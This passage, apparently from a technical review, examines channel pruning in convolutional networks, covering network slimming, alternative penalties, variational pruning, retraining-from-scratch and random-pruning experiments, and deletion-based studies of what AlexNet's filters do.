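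The same normalization keeps a change of scale in one layer from affecting later ones, which Ye and colleagues count as an advantage. But it also means that factors in different layers can be on different scales, and slimming compares them all with one threshold. *AdaPruner* (2021) warns that ranking by γ works at low pruning rates, where the pruned factors are close to zero, but becomes unreliable at high rates and can strip some layers too far. Its own method evaluates whole blocks by their average γ, which a uniform change of scale would also distort.

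Ye and colleagues also use rescaling when they prune a network that someone else has trained. They first multiply its scaling factors by a small number such as 0.01 and divide the next layer's weights by the same number. The network's output hardly changes, but with 0.01 each γ starts a hundred times closer to zero. The gradient for the outgoing weights is also a hundred times smaller, so those weights change little while the γs shrink. Pruning ResNet-101 this way took 5 to 10 passes through ImageNet, whereas training it may take more than a hundred. After pruning, they scale everything back and fine-tune. The number they choose affects how training proceeds, so which channels survive may depend partly on a setting unrelated to what the channels detect.

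Outgoing weights can amplify the signal from a channel whose γ is small, but they can't restore it if γ is exactly zero. Ye and colleagues use soft thresholding to produce exact zeros and prune only those channels. Network slimming uses a percentile threshold, which also removes channels that have small, nonzero factors and may still carry a signal.

### The constant that a channel leaves behind

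A channel with γ = 0 can still affect the next layer. If its β is 0.5, it outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5) = 0.5$ at every position of every image. Suppose the weights for this channel in a filter in the next layer sum to 0.8. The channel then adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to that filter's result, and deleting the channel removes that 0.4.

Because the missing amount is constant, the next layer can absorb it. Ye and colleagues give a rule for each kind of layer. If the next layer has no batch normalization, they add the constant to its bias $b$:

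$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta) \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} ,$$

which here means $b + 0.4$. If it has batch normalization, they subtract the same amount from the stored mean, so that $\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu - 0.4$. The incoming values are 0.4 lower than before and so is the mean, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The variance needs no correction because a constant has none.

This repair is exact only away from the border of the grid. Most convolutional layers pad their input with a rim of zeros so that the filter can be centred on the edge. At the left edge, one column of a 3 × 3 filter then falls on zeros instead of on the channel's 0.5. If that column's weights sum to 0.3, the channel contributes only 0.25 there, and a correction of 0.4 is 0.15 too large. The border takes up 12% of the positions on a 32 × 32 grid and 75% on a 4 × 4 grid. Slimming removes most of its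 channels from deep layers with small grids, where the correction is least accurate.

Liu and colleagues do not make this correction, as Ye and colleagues point out, and leave the repair to fine-tuning. This repair is probably easy where batch normalization follows, because during training the layer recomputes its means from each batch. Some of the damage straight after pruning, such as VGGNet's collapse when it lost 60% of its channels, may therefore come from outdated means.

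A negative β can cause the opposite error, where a channel with a large factor does very little. Suppose channel C has γ = 0.5 and β = −1, channel D has γ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, and $\hat z$ follows a normal distribution. C is positive only where $\hat z$ exceeds 2, which is about 2% of positions, and its output has a standard deviation of about 0.04. D is almost always positive, and its output has a standard deviation of 0.1. Slimming would prune D first, even though its output varies more than C's.

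*The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) takes both parameters into account. It treats the normalized channel as a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation |γ| and scores the filter by its expected output after the activation function. For ReLU this is

$$\beta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\gamma|}\right) + |\gamma|\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\gamma|}\right),$$

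where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. C scores 0.004 and D scores 0.5, so the order is now right. But nearly all of D's score comes from its constant, which a bias could replace. *Batch Normalization Tells You Which Filter is Important* (2021) likewise estimates the distribution of a channel's output from its batch normalization parameters, and needs no images to do so.

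*Receding Neuron Importances for Structured Pruning* (2022) defends ignoring β, reporting that weight decay keeps both parameters small, with most factors between 0 and 1 and the shifts concentrated around 0. But even a small β can matter for pruning if it is large relative to γ. Once the penalty has driven γ to 0.001, a shift of 0.05 makes up almost all of the channel's output, and such shifts can add up across hundreds of deleted channels. The paper replaces the two parameters with a single bounded scale per channel and uses it as the importance score.

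By pruning channels whose scaling factors were exactly zero, Ye and colleagues removed 84% of the parameters from a small four-layer network on CIFAR-10, while its accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.5%. A smaller version with about 208,000 parameters reached 87.6%, compared with 86.3% for a network of similar size that they trained from scratch with layer widths chosen by hand. On ImageNet, pruning reduced ResNet-101 from 44.7 million parameters to 17.3 million and cut its FLOPs by 53%, while its error rose from 23.6% to 25.4%.

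They also pruned a network that separates objects from their background, removing 86% of its parameters. Its results improved on four of five test sets. On the hardest one, where an image may contain several objects, the overlap between its predictions and the correct outlines fell from 83.2% to 79.1%. Some of the discarded channels may have mattered for a kind of image that was rare in training.

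The method also varies the strength of the penalty between layers, in proportion to each channel's memory use, which counts its incoming weights, outgoing weights and the size of its grid. This makes sense for compression, but it means that a channel that uses more memory has to contribute more to avoid removal.

### Duplicate channels

Suppose two channels have identical filters, so that both produce the same $\hat z$. Their shifts are zero, their factors are positive, and they share the same outgoing weight $w$. Together they add

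$$w\,(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z)$$

to the next layer and incur a penalty of $\lambda(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)$. Only the sum matters in either expression. Factors of 1 and 0 give the same function and the same penalty as 0.9 and 0.1, or as 0.5 and 0.5. Nothing in the training loss determines the split, so it depends on the starting weights and on the order in which training happened to present the images.

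If the factors end up at 0.9 and 0.1, slimming may keep one channel and delete the other, although both detect the same pattern. An even split is worse for the network. With factors of 0.5 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, slimming deletes both copies but keeps an unrelated channel with γ = 0.7, even though the pair together contributed more. Weight decay on the factors makes an even split more likely, because for a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when the factors are equal.

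Exact copies are rare, but trained networks contain many filters that detect much the same patterns, and for these the loss depends only weakly on the split. A factor of zero then shows that the finished network does not need that particular channel. The pattern it detected may still be important, since a near-copy may be detecting it.

Some penalties favour one copy over two. If the penalty is the sum of the square roots of the factors, 0.5 and 0.5 give a penalty of 1.41, while 1 and 0 give 1, so the penalty is lower when the signal is concentrated in one channel. This keeps the pattern from disappearing altogether, but it doesn't determine which copy survives, because the penalty treats all channels alike.

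### Penalties that separate the factors

Under slimming's penalty, many factors may lie close to the threshold on either side. Zhuang and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where the factors are densely packed around the cut, so that a channel just above it hardly differs from one just below. Their polarization penalty is meant to open a gap:

$$R(\gamma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( t\,|\gamma_i| - |\gamma_i - \bar\gamma| \Big), \qquad 0 \le \gamma_i \le a .$$

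Here $\bar\gamma$ is the average factor, and $t$ sets the balance between the two terms. The new term lowers the penalty as factors move away from their average in either direction. Zhuang and colleagues prove that, for $t$ between −2 and 2, the penalty alone is smallest when a share $\tfrac12 - \tfrac t4$ of the factors equals $a$ and the rest equal zero. At $t = 1$, a quarter of the channels would remain. Training also includes the classification loss, so the formula no longer predicts the share. Zhuang and colleagues therefore search for values of $t$ and λ that give the saving they want.

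They set $a$ to 1 and choose the threshold from a histogram of the trained factors, at the first dip after the peak near zero. In one layer of ResNet-50, the original penalty gathered the factors into a single cluster near 0.09, while polarization produced one cluster at zero and another well above it.

Removing about half of ResNet-50's FLOPs lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.15% to 74.88% with slimming and to 75.63% with polarization. Heavier pruning gave larger differences. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a simple alternative that narrows every layer by the same proportion, without selecting channels. In the table, the percentage in brackets is the share of FLOPs removed.

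| Network and data | Accuracy, unpruned | Uniformly narrower | Slimming | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.80% | 92.25% (70%) | 91.20% (68%) | 92.63% (71%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.15% | 73.78% (70%) | 70.61% (70%) | 74.15% (70%) |
| MobileNet v2, ImageNet | 72.0% | 63.71% (61%) | 65.65% (56%) | 67.49% (57%) |

On both ResNets, heavy slimming did worse than making all layers narrower. On MobileNet v2, a network designed for phones, slimming did better but removed less. Because the comparison covers complete procedures, the poor results may have come from the strong penalty harming training rather than from the choice of channels. Still, these results give little reason to believe that the channels with the largest γ matter most when pruning is this severe. Even polarization beat uniform narrowing by less than half a point on the ResNets.

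Bui and colleagues keep slimming's percentile threshold but replace |γ| with penalties that press hard on small factors and lightly on large ones. Three of these are

$$|\gamma|^p \;\; (0<p<1), \qquad \frac{(a+1)|\gamma|}{a+|\gamma|}, \qquad \lambda|\gamma| - \frac{\gamma^2}{2a} \;\text{ up to } |\gamma| = a\lambda, \text{ then constant.}$$

The three penalties are ℓp, transformed ℓ1 and the minimax concave penalty (MCP), whose formula already includes the strength λ. A fourth, SCAD, resembles MCP. All are nonconvex: their curves flatten as the factor grows, whereas |γ| rises in a straight line. For transformed ℓ1 with $a = 1$, the penalty's pull toward zero is four times as strong at γ = 0 as at γ = 1. Each accuracy below is an average over five VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, with 70% of the channels pruned.

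| Penalty | Before pruning | After pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (original slimming) | 93.63% | 28.28% | 93.91% |
| ℓp, p = 3/4 | 93.53% | 88.87% | 93.90% |
| ℓp, p = 1/2 | 93.57% | 40.07% | 93.77% |
| ℓp, p = 1/4 | 86.97% | 47.59% | 92.15% |
| Transformed ℓ1, a = 1 | 93.55% | 93.54% | 93.86% |
| Transformed ℓ1, a = 0.5 | 93.15% | 93.14% | 93.75% |
| MCP, a = 10,000 | 93.69% | 40.24% | 94.12% |
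| SCAD, a = 15,000 | 93.64% | 52.72% | 93.94% |

After retraining, all but one of the penalties are within 0.4 points of each other, so the final accuracy is almost no help in judging which one identified unimportant channels. The accuracy straight after pruning is much more informative. Networks trained with transformed ℓ1 lost 70% of their channels and about 90% of their parameters, and classified as well as before without further training, so in those networks a small γ did mark a removable channel. Any constants the deleted channels carried cannot have mattered either, since Bui and colleagues did not correct for them.

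Transformed ℓ1 also has limits. With 75% of the channels removed, accuracy before retraining fell to 86.83% for $a = 1$ and 92.38% for $a = 0.5$. The very steep penalty with $p = 1/4$ had already lowered accuracy by almost seven points before any pruning.

### Variational pruning and the word "interpretable"

Zhao, Ni and colleagues, in *Variational Convolutional Neural Network Pruning*, also object to ignoring the shift. Their solution is to multiply the shift by the factor as well, so that the channel's output before ReLU becomes

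$$\gamma \hat z + \gamma\beta = \gamma(\hat z + \beta) .$$

A factor of zero now silences the channel completely, and no constant remains to absorb.

They also object to judging a channel by a single value of γ, since the value can change a great deal over a few training steps. They learn a normal distribution for each factor instead, with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, and each training step draws γ from it at random. The loss has a term that grows as this distribution moves away from a normal distribution centred on zero. The term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. When both have the same standard deviation, as in their experiments, it reduces to

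$$\sum_i \frac{m_i^2}{2 s_i^2} .$$

One pruning rule removes a channel if its mean is below 0.02 and its standard deviation is below 0.01. If all channels have the same standard deviation, the decision again depends on one number per channel, the mean.

The random draws make rescaling less of a problem. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in γ, channel A's outgoing weight of 10 would make its contribution vary by 0.1, compared with 0.01 if γ and the weight were both 1. Small factors with large outgoing weights therefore make the network's output noisier, which discourages them during training. Duplicates remain a problem because a squared penalty is lowest when two copies share the signal equally. With such a low threshold, both copies would probably survive pruning.

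Zhao and colleagues do not fine-tune after pruning. Removing 62% of VGG-16's channels changed its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.25% to 93.18%, and removing 40% of ResNet-50's changed its accuracy on ImageNet from 75.1% to 75.2%. With 74% of its channels removed, their ResNet-164 had 93.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a slimmed version, also without fine-tuning, had only 47.7% with 60% removed. They attribute the slimmed version's collapse to pruning by a single value.

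The strength of the penalty may explain it just as well. Bui and colleagues also slimmed ResNet-164 with the ordinary penalty and judged it by single values, but they set λ five times as high as Liu and colleagues had, and its accuracy stayed stable under pruning. A stronger penalty leaves more factors close enough to zero that their channels can be removed without harm.

Zhao and colleagues call their method "interpretable", referring to how it chooses which channels to prune. They argue that when the factors fluctuate during training, pruning at any one moment removes channels arbitrarily, and nobody can explain why one channel was removed and another kept. In their view, a distribution makes the choice more stable and has useful mathematical properties. Their experiments measure accuracy and size, but do not test the claim of stability by comparing which channels survive in separate training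 runs. They also do not examine what the surviving channels detect.

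## Retraining experiments on the surviving structure

A slimmed network's accuracy after fine-tuning depends on both the number of channels left in each layer and the trained weights of those channels. To separate the two effects, researchers can keep the channel counts, discard the weights and retrain the narrow network from random values. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) did this for slimming and six other pruning methods. Its first author, Zhuang Liu, had also devised network slimming, so the study partly tests his own method.

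When a channel-pruned network is retrained from a new random initialization, pruning determines only the number of channels in each layer. Suppose pruning shrinks a layer from 64 channels to 39. Before training, the layer's filters are all random draws from the same distribution, so it makes no difference which 39 channels survived.

### Training the pruned shape from random weights

A narrow network needs less computation per image than the original, so training it for the same number of passes through the data takes less total computation. Liu, Sun and colleagues therefore used two training lengths. One kept the original number of passes (160 on CIFAR, 90 on ImageNet). The other roughly matched the original's total computation, so a network with half the FLOPs got twice as many passes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the inherited weights for 40 passes on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet, normally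 at the lowest learning rate of the original schedule. The table gives accuracies for slimming, with CIFAR figures averaged over five runs.

| Network and data | Channels pruned | Unpruned | Fine-tuned | Random weights, same passes | Random weights, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 93.53% | 93.60% | 93.30% | 93.81% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 95.04% | 94.23% | 94.58% | 94.71% |
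| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 94.10% | 93.87% | 93.58% | 93.85% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 72.63% | 72.32% | 71.94% | 73.08% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 60% | 76.80% | 74.17% | 75.05% | 75.73% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 60% | 73.82% | 72.46% | 72.62% | 72.91% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 50% | 70.84% | 68.62% | 70.00% | 71.18% |

With the larger budget, random weights did better than inherited ones in eight of ten CIFAR comparisons, including some not shown in the table. Most differences were a few tenths of a point, about as large as the variation between runs. With the smaller budget, neither was consistently better. The inherited weights gave the slimmed networks no clear advantage, but the results at moderate pruning levels give little reason to think they did harm.

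After heavier pruning, training from random weights worked much better than fine-tuning. When ResNet-164 lost 90% of its channels, fine-tuning reached 82.06% on CIFAR-10, while random weights reached 87.55% with the smaller training budget and 88.44% with the larger one. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that inherited weights can trap a network in a poor solution. The learning rate may also explain much of the difference. Fine-tuning at a low rate changes the weights slowly, and a network pruned this heavily probably needs large changes. In the original slimming experiments, fine-tuning on CIFAR restarted at the full rate. Liu, Sun and colleagues also tested longer fine-tuning on VGG-16 after filter-norm pruning. Accuracy was 93.40% after 40 passes and 93.45% after 160, compared with 93.62% from random weights. But that network had lost far fewer channels, and the test varied the length of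 fine-tuning, not its learning rate.

Results for some later methods contradict the general finding. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that its own method and several other recent ones beat retraining from random weights. These methods adapt the weights and the pruning decisions to each other during training, so the remaining weights may be a better starting point.

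Whether the surviving channels are the ones that matter depends on what "matter" means. Retraining shows that a small network can reach the same accuracy without inheriting those particular detectors, but not that the original network could have done without them. The retrained network may learn similar edge and texture detectors again, since it is trained on the same images. Liu, Sun and colleagues compared accuracies and the distribution of weights, not what the channels detect.

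### Slimming's widths against uniform narrowing

If the inherited weights are unnecessary, the benefit of slimming may come from how many channels it keeps in each layer. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of narrow network from random weights, one with slimming's layer widths and one that kept the same share of channels in every layer. On VGG-16, the networks with slimming's widths matched the accuracy of the uniformly narrowed ones with a fifth of the parameters.

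The widths were also stable. In five runs that each removed 60% of VGG-16's channels, the second and fourth layers always kept all their channels (64 and 128). The eleventh kept 48 of 512 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Liu, Sun and colleagues then averaged the widths over each stage (a set of layers with the same grid size) and built new networks with those averages. These did as well as networks with the exact widths. Averages from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 also worked for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, where they clearly beat uniform narrowing. The second network reused no trained channels from the first, so the benefit must have come from the widths.

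The size of that benefit depends on whether one counts parameters or computation. The published widths imply about 2.5 million convolutional weights for the slimmed VGG-16 and about 2.4 million for a version with every layer at 40% of its original width. But the slimmed network needs about 180 million multiplications per image and the uniform one only about 50 million, because slimming leaves the early layers wide and the network applies each weight in those layers at up to 1,024 positions. A comparison at equal parameters therefore gives the slimmed architecture several times as much computation.

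*Slimmable Pruned Neural Networks* (Kuratsu and Nakamura, 2022) compared slimming's uneven widths with uniform widths at equal FLOPs on ImageNet. The uneven widths raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 points for VGGNet, 1.2 to 1.5 for ResNet-50 and 1.3 to 3.1 for two versions of MobileNet. These results suggest that uneven widths help, but they don't isolate the effect of width. The networks were slimmable, meaning that several widths share one set of weights, and the ResNet also used a new way of handling shortcuts.

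On ResNet-164 and CIFAR-10, Liu, Sun and colleagues found that the slimmed structure had no significant advantage over uniform narrowing. Slimming had pruned this network almost uniformly. With 60% of channels removed, it kept 35% in the first stage and 40% in the third. VGG-16 was much more unbalanced, and at the same pruning level slimming kept every channel in the second stage but only 13% in the fifth.

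### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about starting weights in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They conjecture that a large, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork, which they call a winning ticket, whose connections and starting weights happen to be well suited to training. To find one, they train the network, prune it, and return the remaining weights to their starting values. Trained alone, such a subnetwork can match or exceed the original's accuracy and learn faster. The same connections did worse when they were given new random starting weights.

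Frankle and Carbin pruned individual weights, mostly in small networks and at low learning rates. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested whether these choices explain the disagreement. They pruned 80% of VGG-16's weights, then trained the remaining network from its original starting values (the "winning ticket") and from new random ones. At an initial learning rate of 0.01, the winning ticket reached 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the random start 92.07%. At 0.1, both reached higher accuracy and were nearly the same, at 93.74% and 93.72%. The winning ticket had an advantage only at the lower rate, possibly because small steps leave the final weights close to their starting values, so those values matter more.

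With filter-norm pruning, the original starting values didn't help at either learning rate. For the more heavily pruned of two ResNet-56 versions, the winning ticket reached 92.78% accuracy and the random start 92.90% at a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.01, they reached 89.75% and 89.81%. Liu, Sun and colleagues did not repeat this test with slimming. Researchers are still actively studying the lottery ticket hypothesis for other kinds of pruning, but *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of agreed experimental settings among the topic's problems.

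Weight pruning and channel pruning are likely to behave differently here because weight pruning preserves more detail about a layer's structure. In a layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters of size 3 × 3, weight pruning leaves a map of which of the 36,864 weights survived. Replacing the surviving weights with random values keeps this map, which may record useful connections between particular channels. After channel pruning and the same replacement, only the numbers of input and output channels remain.

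The inherited values also seem to matter more for weight pruning on a large dataset. ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.09% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. The same sparse network reached 74.91% when trained from random weights with the larger training budget. Liu, Sun and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including the difficulty of training very sparse networks from the start.

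Weight pruning and channel pruning also differ in how much capacity they leave. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Li, Adamczewski and colleagues, 2022) points out that weight pruning can leave as many filters as the original network had, so it can remove a large share of the weights before accuracy suffers. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) found that the damage from removing half of a layer's weights depended on how many channels stayed active, in a small convolutional network that detects attacks on connected devices. The layer had 64 filters with three weights each, and the experiment kept 96 of the 192 weights. Spreading them over all 64 filters damaged none of the classes that the network distinguishes, while keeping 32 filters whole and emptying the rest damaged twelve. With only 38 weights left, spreading no longer helped, because a filter with a single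 weight can only rescale its input.

### Choosing channels at random

Another control keeps the trained weights but picks the channels at random. A criterion that finds the features that matter should beat a random choice of the same size. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, removed the same share of filters from each layer of VGG-16, working backwards from the last convolutional layer. They fine-tuned for one pass after each layer and then for 12 passes with a tenth of ImageNet's training images. In a second test they fine-tuned the final network on all the images. The unpruned network's accuracy was 69%, and the table shows the results with half the filters removed.

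| How the filters were chosen | Fine-tuned on a tenth of the data | Fine-tuned on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.9% | 67.0% |
| Sum of absolute weights | 59.3% | 67.6% |
| Mean output | 57.0% | 66.6% |
| Share of zeros in the output | 56.4% | 67.1% |
| Variety of outputs (entropy) | 54.9% | 66.4% |
| Gradient of the loss | 54.3% | 66.6% |

With little data, only the filter norm clearly beat random pruning, and its lead shrank to about half a point with the full dataset. On ResNet-50, after half the filters were removed from the first layer of every block, random pruning reached 68.3%, slightly better than the filter norm's 67.7%. Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to the network's plasticity, its ability to adapt when the remaining filters are retrained.

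Even before fine-tuning, random pruning did no more damage than the other criteria, except in VGG-16's first four layers, where pruning by filter norm did less damage. Mittal and colleagues also pruned for 52 of the ImageNet classes. They ranked filters by their gradients on images of those classes alone, which should favour the features those classes need. At 50% pruning, this ranking gave 79.5% accuracy, while random pruning gave 82.0%.

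These results weaken the case for several importance scores, but Mittal and colleagues did not test γ, and they trained their networks without a penalty to prepare channels for removal. Bui and colleagues removed the 70% of channels with the smallest γ from their transformed ℓ1 networks with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing a random 70% would probably have reduced accuracy severely, though their figures don't include that comparison.

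Li, Adamczewski and colleagues use "random channel pruning" in a different sense. They draw the layer widths at random and let a criterion choose the channels within each layer. They sample 100 sets of widths that meet a FLOPs target, prune a network to each set, and adjust its weights so that its layers reproduce the original outputs as closely as possible. They fine-tune the best five networks briefly, then the best one for 25 more passes on ImageNet. The method is therefore a search among randomly drawn candidates, and errors kept falling as they raised the number of candidates to 1,000.

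Li, Adamczewski and colleagues ran this search with six criteria, again without γ. With about 70% of ResNet-50's operations left, the errors ranged from 24.33% to 24.77%, compared with 23.85% for the unpruned network. Extending the fine-tuning of a pruned ResNet-50 from 25 to 100 passes lowered its error by 0.75 points, more than the 0.44-point spread between criteria. Each criterion also ended up with different widths, so small differences in error between criteria mean little. They also found that slightly changing a network's widths hardly changes its accuracy, so many width profiles can be about equally good.

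Newer networks show a similar pattern until very few channels remain. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compares random choice with two selection rules on ConvNeXt-Base. All three gave similar results up to 90% pruning. At 98%, a rule that favours diverse channels reached 82.20% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.72% for random choice and 80.17% for the other rule, called Energy. Diversity may matter here because a small set of channels has no room for duplicates.

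Random removal isn't always easy to repair. In *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (2025), VGG-11's accuracy on a 100-class task fell from 76% to 1% after it lost randomly chosen connections between filters, rather than whole channels. Retraining brought it back only to 61%, but the training was short. *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) compares random and guided choices of whether each step removes filters or a whole layer. The guided choice could prune ResNets further before accuracy fell. Outside convolutional networks, *S4oP* (2026) picks channels at random in state space models, which process sequences, on the grounds that the number removed from each layer matters more than which ones they are.

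### Reading a profile of layer widths

The surviving widths can mislead as a guide to where a network has more channels than it needs. Liu and colleagues' supplement lists the widths of the compact VGGNet behind slimming's twentyfold reduction, and layers 9 to 15 each keep exactly 32 of their original 512 channels. This could be misread as evidence that 32 features are enough at each of these seven depths.

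The pruning rule produced that number. The network had gone through four rounds of pruning, and no layer could lose more than half of its channels in one round. The smallest possible width for these layers was therefore

$$\frac{512}{2^4} = 32 .$$

Liu and colleagues don't give this calculation, but it follows from their settings. It also shows that all seven layers lost the maximum in all four rounds, because a single smaller cut would have left more than 32 channels. Pruning by scaling factor alone would have removed at least half of each layer's channels in every round, so without the limit some layers might have become much narrower. The network's error of 5.96% shows that 32 channels per layer were enough after retraining, but not how many each layer needed.

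Other widths in the same network do reflect the scaling factors. The eighth layer kept 40 of 256 channels, well above its minimum of 16, and the second kept 62 of 64. The last layer kept 38 of 512, so it must have lost less than half in at least one round. The single-pass VGG-16 is easier to interpret because slimming reached its widths in one cut. Its eighth to thirteenth layers average 217, 120, 63, 48, 62 and 89 channels. In both networks, most of the surplus is in the deep layers.

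The retraining experiments support the broad pattern of wide early layers and narrow late ones, since networks with that shape needed fewer parameters for the same accuracy. They don't support finer distinctions, such as whether the eleventh layer needs fewer channels than the twelfth. Factors in different layers can be on different scales, and small changes in width make little difference to accuracy. The pattern also depends on both the network and the task, since slimming left most of VGG-A's convolutional channels in place on ImageNet.

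Where the profile shows a narrow layer, the network can probably do with fewer channels. The layer would keep the same number of channels whether the removed ones were near-copies of others, detected nothing useful, or carried features that the remaining filters can learn to replace.

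## Deleting filters to find out what they do

Researchers can learn what a filter does by removing it from a trained network and measuring which images the network now gets wrong. The width of a pruned layer doesn't show what the removed channels did. The experiment needs neither scaling factors nor a special penalty during training, so it also works on networks without batch normalization. The studies below remove or silence whole filters, neurons or attention heads rather than single weights. None of them examines a network produced by slimming.

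### The accuracy lost without a filter

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning*, score filter $i$ in layer $L$ by its classification accuracy reduction (CAR):

$$\mathrm{CAR}(i,L) = \mathrm{Acc}(N) - \mathrm{Acc}(N_{-i,L}) .$$

Here $N$ is the network and $N_{-i,L}$ is the same network without that filter and its connections to the next layer. If accuracy falls from 57.0% to 56.8%, the filter scores 0.2 points. The score is negative if the network does better without the filter. The idea comes from random forests, which combine many decision trees and rank input variables in a similar way.

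Rescaling a channel can change its place in slimming's ranking, but it doesn't affect this index because the network's outputs stay the same. Near-copies are still a problem. If two filters detect the same red-green edge, deleting either one alone has little effect, so both score close to zero.

The algorithm avoids this mistake by working greedily. It computes the index for every filter in one layer, deletes the filter with the lowest score, optionally retrains the network briefly, and computes all the scores again. Once the first red-green filter is gone, the second one's score rises, so the algorithm keeps it.

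This takes a lot of computation. Reducing a layer from 256 filters to 154 requires 102 rounds and 20,961 accuracy measurements. *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2021) reports that one round on the first layer of AlexNet took about 45 minutes, and the whole layer took 72 hours. Removing five filters per round cut the total to 14 hours without reducing accuracy.

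They let AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy fall from 57% to 54%, a relative drop of about 5%. Within that limit, the algorithm could remove 67 of the second layer's 256 filters without retraining, while a rule based on the average size of outgoing weights could remove only 39. With fine-tuning, the algorithm could remove 103, or 102 in the 2017 version. Fine-tuning adjusted the other layers but left the pruned layer's weights fixed, so its surviving filters were still those of the original network. Slimming followed by fine-tuning changes the surviving filters too.

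Even a good index doesn't necessarily identify a unique set of important filters. On LeNet, a small digit classifier, pruning by CAR and by the outgoing-weight rule gave similar accuracy until very few filters remained. When each rule had kept 8 of the 20 first-layer filters, the two sets shared 4, compared with an average of 3.2 for random sets of that size. In the second layer, each rule kept 10 of the 50 filters and the two sets shared 6, far more than chance would predict.

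Shortcuts can also hide a filter's contribution. When Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed every filter from one layer in the first residual block of ResNet-50, accuracy fell by less than 15%, and by less than 5% after fine-tuning, because the shortcut carried information past the empty layer.

### Groups of look-alike filters

In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) examined which patterns the algorithm had removed. They ran a million image patches through AlexNet, displayed the nine that most strongly activated each second-layer filter, and sorted the 256 filters by eye into 30 groups that responded to similar-looking patterns. After the algorithm removed 102 filters, most groups still had at least one, so they conclude that the pruned filters had been redundant.

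Random pruning would probably have produced much the same result. It would remove each filter with a probability of about 0.4, so a group of eight would disappear completely less than one time in a thousand ($0.4^8$), and a group of four would keep at least one member 97% of the time. Abbasi-Asl and Yu compared their method's accuracy with that of random pruning but did not compare which groups survived.

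The differences between groups are more informative. In the 2021 version, the algorithm removed none of the eight filters for diagonal patterns, none of the six for the opposite diagonal and only one of nine for curves. Random pruning would keep all 14 diagonal filters less than once in a thousand attempts. The chance of finding some equally striking result among about 20 groups is higher, but the network does seem to depend on these detectors. The diagonal filters look alike, yet the algorithm kept them all, which is evidence against treating similar-looking filters as redundant. They may respond to slightly different angles or stripe widths.

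The algorithm removed 170 of the 384 filters in the third layer, including four of eight dog-head detectors and four of eight blob detectors. Abbasi-Asl and Yu take this as a sign of redundancy in both groups. But 170 filters is 44% of the layer, so removing that many at random would delete an average of 3.5 filters from a group of eight.

### Colour and shape

Of the first 20 filters that the algorithm removed from AlexNet's first layer, 17 were selective for colour, as were 14 of the first 20 removed from the second layer. Abbasi-Asl and Yu infer that shape often matters more than colour for recognizing objects. The 2021 version gives 15 instead of 17 for the first layer, so the exact count is not very stable.

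These figures are hard to interpret without the share of colour filters in each layer, which Abbasi-Asl and Yu do not report. If half of a layer's filters were selective for colour, random pruning would remove about 10 colour filters in the first 20. If three quarters were, it would remove about 15, and the result for the second layer would not be evidence.

The index also measures the loss from deleting one filter at a time. If a layer has many similar colour filters, each will score low even if the network needs colour. The greedy procedure would keep the last few, but the first 20 deletions happen before so few are left. A better test would compare the damage from deleting all the colour filters together with the damage from deleting the same number of shape filters.

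Colour does matter for some classes. In the long 2017 version, most of the classes on which the pruned network did worse depend on colour, such as the European fire salamander, the lorikeet (a bright parrot) and the spiny lobster. A few such classes out of 1,000 have little effect on the average. A network trained to tell parrots apart would probably rank its filters differently.

The experiments support the conclusion that AlexNet can lose several of its colour filters with little effect on average ImageNet accuracy. They do not show that object recognition in general relies on shape first, because the evidence comes from one network and from filters that two researchers sorted by eye.

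Pruning the second layer also lowered accuracy by more than 3% in over half of the classes. Two of the versions report that 49% of the classes had accuracies no more than 3% below the original's, while the long 2017 version reports 24%.

### Damage to individual classes

Abbasi-Asl and Yu use a variant of their index, $\mathrm{CAR}^c$, to measure how much accuracy a single class $c$ loses when a filter is deleted. The names of the classes that lose the most then describe the filter in words. For example, one filter in AlexNet's fifth layer responds most strongly to patches with smooth elliptical curves. Deleting it reduced accuracy most for classes such as "steep arch bridge" and "soup bowl", and least for classes such as "mailbag" and "altar".

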